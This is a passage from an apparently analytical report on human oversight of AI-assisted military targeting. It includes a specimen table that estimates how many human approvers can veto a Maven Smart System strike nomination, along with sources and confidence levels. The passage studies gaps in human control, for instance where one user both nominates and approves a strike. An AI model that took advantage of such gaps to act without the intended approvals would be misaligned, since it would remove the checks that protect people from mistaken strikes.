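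Directive 3000.09 has a similar list for autonomous weapons, which need a new senior review if their algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change substantially. A replacement language model may make different mistakes even if the number of human decision points stays the same, so the unit should at least measure again how many mistakes its approvers catch.

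### A specimen entry

This entry covers one output of one system, as an outsider might record it. High confidence would require a unit's own records. Medium confidence means official material or a detailed account supports the figure, and low confidence means the sources conflict or the figure is mostly inferred.

| Item | Entry | Sources | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and date | Maven Smart System, December 2026 | CSIS | Medium |
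| Model | Claude, and possibly Grok, in the Iran war; current model unconfirmed | CSIS, Just Security | Medium for the war, low for December |
| Output | Nomination of a vehicle for a dynamic strike | The Washington Post; Defense One disagrees | Low |
| A | 2–4 | Stanley's demonstration, Probasco, Air Force doctrine | Medium |
| H | About 1 | Stanley's demonstration | Medium |
| T | Minutes | Stanley's demonstration | Medium |
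| Veto windows | Unknown | – | – |
| Review time | Unknown | – | – |
| Effective count | Not estimated; approvers may share one screen and one database | Reporting on Minab | Low |
| Lowest A for another output | 0 or 1, for a faulty query | Inferred from Defense One's account | Low |
| Evidence that would narrow the range | One unit's delegation orders and approval log | – | – |

The low end of A assumes that one user both nominates the vehicle and approves the attack, so only this user and the weapon's crew can refuse. If a unit's log showed a separate approving officer on every permitted path, the range would narrow to three or four. The figure for MSS as a whole would still be zero or one if its users may also let a model write their queries.
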